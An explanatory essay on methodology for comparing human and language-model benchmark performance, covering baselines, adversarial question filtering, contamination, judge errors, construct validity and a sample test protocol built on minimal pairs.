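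Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for their glow sticks because something was too big. With few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but with more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Defenders of a model could blame any failure on an obstacle. For example, models can solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does IJK become?", but they do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Two researchers took this as evidence that models can't reason by analogy in general. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the alphabet, which models do badly without code. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for this kind of excuse. The obstacle has to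 lower performance, and it has to be separate from the ability being tested. Researchers can check the first condition by giving the model a tool for counting. The second depends on what we mean by analogy, so researchers should define that before they see the results.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating the human way of solving a problem as the only real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by combining an estimate with a rule about the last digits. Few people add like that, but the method should be judged by how many different sums it can handle. Similarity to people is a poor measure of ability. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would probably score badly on a scheme that rates how "brain-like" a system is by comparing it with adults.

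### Who represents people

Many tests have no human score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people.

A human score depends on who takes the test and why. The 71.5% on the car wash question came from people who wanted to get back to a phone game. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving ARC grid puzzles, cautions that its averages show only "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at a particular rate of pay.

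The choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion even when the people tested are the same. ARC Prize published the results of 342 attempts at the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3. We can calculate at least three human baselines from these results and compare them with a hypothetical model that completes 15 of the games, or 60%.

| Human baseline | Score | The model is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games that at least two people completed | 100% | behind |
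| Attempts that succeeded | 42% | ahead |
| Games that more than half of the players completed | 24% | ahead |

The first baseline shows whether people can do the task at all, and the second shows how likely a given attempt is to succeed. The first rises with the number of people who try. If each person has a one-in-five chance of completing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten people complete it is 62%. With 54 people, the number who played one of the games, the chance is over 99.9%.

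Using the best human attempt as the baseline sets an even higher standard. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best result. It paid the experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before the tasks and gave them the same coding agent, computing budget and time limit as the models. This baseline suits a comparison with top researchers, but it may not match any one person's performance. If two experts each do brilliantly on a different half of the tasks and badly on the rest, the baseline will be brilliant on all of them.

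For general abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a large sample of adults who match the population and have finished secondary school. These people should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. The reported result would be the percentage of the sample that the system beats. The paper advises against using the best person's score as the standard, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

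People and models should have equivalent tools. A model's reasoning text works rather like a notepad, so people compared with a reasoning model should have pen and paper. If the claim is that most adults find an everyday question easy, testing only people with at least a secondary education could make the human score too high.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, add some practical rules. Researchers should try out the test on a few people first, recruit participants from outside their own team, pay them fairly, check that they are attentive and report how much their scores vary. Researchers don't always follow such basic rules. For example, Cowley and colleagues cite a claim of better-than-human image recognition that relied on a single person's answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical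 and biological knowledge, asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

### Questions kept because models fail them

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected 2,500 very difficult academic questions, rejecting any that leading models could already answer. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7% at first and o1 scored 8%. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. Better models could explain a rise like this, but so could the way the researchers chose the questions.

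Suppose a model and a person each have a 90% chance of getting any question right, and all their errors are random. A researcher gives the model 1,000 questions and keeps the 100 it gets wrong. On this new test, the model's score is 0%, while the person's is about 90%. A newer model with the same ability would also score about 90%, and so would the old model if it were retested. The person's apparent advantage and the newer model's apparent improvement both come entirely from how the questions were selected.

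In practice, some errors are random and others reflect real weaknesses. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions contain a trap. The model gets only 30% of these right and 95% of the others, while people get 95% right on both kinds. The model will fail about 70 trap questions and 45 ordinary ones, so the researcher keeps about 115.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 115 kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, first try | 88.5% | 0% |
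| Same model, second try | 88.5% | 55% |
| People | 95% | 95% |

The selected questions reveal a real weakness, since most of the 115 contain the trap. But the gap on them fell from 95 points on the first try to 40 on the second, and the gap over all the questions is 6.5 points. Researchers who filter questions should therefore retest the same model on the ones they keep and measure progress from the second score.

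Random errors can't explain much of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. If models had failed those questions mainly by bad luck, they would have got many of them right on another try, but the models of early 2025 got far fewer right than that. Newer models are better, or their developers have trained them for this kind of exam, as the University of Sydney article suggests.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of four existing tests. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with a strong model, none scored above 45%, which was only slightly better than chance. The ranking of the models depended on which one did the filtering, and that model's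 own score suffered most. People also disagreed about the answers to an unusually large share of the remaining questions, so this kind of filter keeps unclear questions as well as hard ones.

Humanity's First Exam used a milder filter, but it also kept only questions that nearly all of its human raters had answered correctly. This selection can raise the human score. If people make random errors on 5% of questions and a researcher drops every question they missed, they will score 100% on the rest.

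### The mirror test

When we look only at questions that people get right and models get wrong, we can easily forget that people get other questions wrong. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*.

A simple remedy is to collect the opposite cases from the same set of questions, those that people fail and models pass. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores, so:

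human score − model score = share only people get right − share only the model gets right

A fair comparison counts the questions that only the model gets right as well as those that only people get right. Suppose people and a model answer the same 1,000 questions. If people get 120 right that the model misses, and the model gets 90 right that people miss, people are ahead by three percentage points. An article that reported only the 120 would make the gap look larger.

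Opposite cases aren't hard to find. Many people get growth puzzles like the one about lily pads wrong, but models seldom do. Other trick questions fool both people and models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a school maths problem that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong, as people do, and compares such errors to human cognitive biases.

The mirror test still depends on the original set of questions. A set full of trivia would favour models, and one full of tangled lines would favour people. Nobody has a fair sample of all possible questions, so a claim of a gap should always describe the kind of question it applies to.

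### Familiar questions and biased judges

If a model saw the test questions in training, its score may hide a gap. Bean and colleagues think some such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers can also gradually adapt their methods to a popular test without training on any of its questions. The review recommends keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

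Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. A lower score on these may only mean that they are harder, so people should answer both sets too:

extra fall = (model's old score − new score) − (people's old score − new score)

If a model's score falls from 95% on old questions to 75% on new ones, while people's scores fall from 94% to 90%, the model has fallen 16 points more than people. That would be good evidence that the model benefited from having seen the old questions or very similar ones.

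Judges can introduce errors too. A judge that has been told the intended trap may find it where it doesn't apply. For example, a note about a constraint led GPT-5.4 to reject correct answers. A judge should therefore be given only the correct answer to the question it is marking, and shouldn't be told whether a person or a model wrote the reply.

Small marking errors matter most when models are nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly, and a judge rejects 5% of the correct answers and every wrong one. The model's reported score will be about 92%, and more than 60% of its recorded errors will be the judge's mistakes.

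### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can avoid all these problems and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay that questions the claim in its title, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a system that successfully identified skin cancers in photographs. The system relied partly on whether a photograph included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to have one.

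One good check for such shortcuts is to leave out information that the task should require. *An Exam for Active Observers* tested GPT-5.5 on its 85 visual questions without the pictures. The model got two right, compared with nine when it could see the pictures. Guesswork could therefore explain some of those nine correct answers, but people could not have scored 94% to 98% without the pictures.

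Results from other tests also help show what a test measures. Several benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and a model that does well on one should usually do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this *convergent validity*. A test also needs *discriminant validity*, which means that its scores distinguish this ability from others. For instance, scores on a test of common sense should correlate more strongly with scores on other common sense tests than with scores on algebra tests. This is hard to establish for language models, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

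Nearly half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave no evidence of their validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published themselves, so current practice may be better or worse.

A test that is valid for people may not be valid for models. The University of Sydney article uses the bar exam as an example. A person who passes can probably learn to advise a nervous client, but a model's pass is much weaker evidence of that ability. Failing an easy question also tells us less about a model than about a person. If someone told you to leave your car at home when you go to the car wash, you would doubt their judgment on many other things, but a model that gives the same advice may still be an excellent programmer.

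### A protocol for one claimed gap

Suppose a team wants to test whether leading models are more likely than adults to overlook that something needs to be present. It could write minimal pairs. The first version of one pair might read: "My dog is asleep and the groomer is five minutes away. I'm going there for his haircut. Should I wake him or leave him here?" In the second version, the owner is going there for a new dog brush, so the dog can stay asleep.

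The team writes 400 new pairs without trying any of them on a model. A panel sees each question with its intended answer and rejects any that are unclear or unfair. Since the panel knows the answers, it won't remove questions just because people tend to miss them. The team replaces any rejected pairs, chooses 200 at random for the first test and locks the rest away.

The main measure is selectivity, which penalises a model that always wakes the dog. If selectivity varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.055 (1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √200). Repeating the same pairs can't reduce this margin by much, since most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of pairs.

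Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, so each model answers every version ten times, each time in a new conversation. It repeats this in two harnesses, a plain one without tools or memory and the developer's own product with its usual settings. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because that is what people use, but they acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. Comparing scores from the two harnesses would show how large that effect is, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

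For the human baseline, 400 adults from the general population answer 20 questions each and never see both versions of a pair. That gives 20 answers to each of the 400 versions. Participants get the same instructions as the models, as well as pen and paper, a fair hourly wage and a bonus for every correct answer. They can't use a search engine or a chatbot. Someone who spots one trap will look for more, so the team mixes in ordinary questions and analyses each person's first answer separately. The attention checks must not resemble the traps, because they would then exclude people who miss the traps. Everyone chooses between two options, so a program can mark the answers.

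The team publishes its analysis plan before running any model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, similarly calls for a plan after the test is ready but before anyone uses it. In the plan, the team might commit to reporting a gap only if people's selectivity is higher than the model's by more than 0.05, even after allowing for the margin of error. Without such a commitment, a team that made 60 comparisons could expect about three to look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

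Extra versions of the questions, which a second group of people also answers, would help to explain any gap.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| The model doesn't know that a groomer needs the dog to be there | Missing knowledge |
| It knows this when asked directly but still leaves the dog at home | Unused knowledge |
| Its errors increase faster than people's when the story moves the dog several times | A poor world model |
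| It does worse on pairs about weight, touch or movement than on equally hard pairs about paperwork, and pictures help more than words | Missing grounding |
| It does much worse, and people don't, when invented words replace "dog" and "groomer" and the question states the rule | Trouble with symbols |
| The gap disappears in the developer's product | Memory, tools or settings |
| Well-paid people miss the same questions | No gap, or unclear questions |

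More than one of these results could occur, and some could have other causes. Invented words, for example, also remove familiar phrases a model may rely on, so a lower score wouldn't prove that the model can't handle variables. The team should say in its plan how large each effect must be to count.

A year later, the team gives newer models both the 200 old pairs and the 200 locked ones, which a new group of people also answers. The team divided the pairs at random, so the two halves should be about equally hard. A model that does much better on the old half has probably benefited from exposure to those questions. If a model also does as well as people on the locked half, this particular gap has closed.
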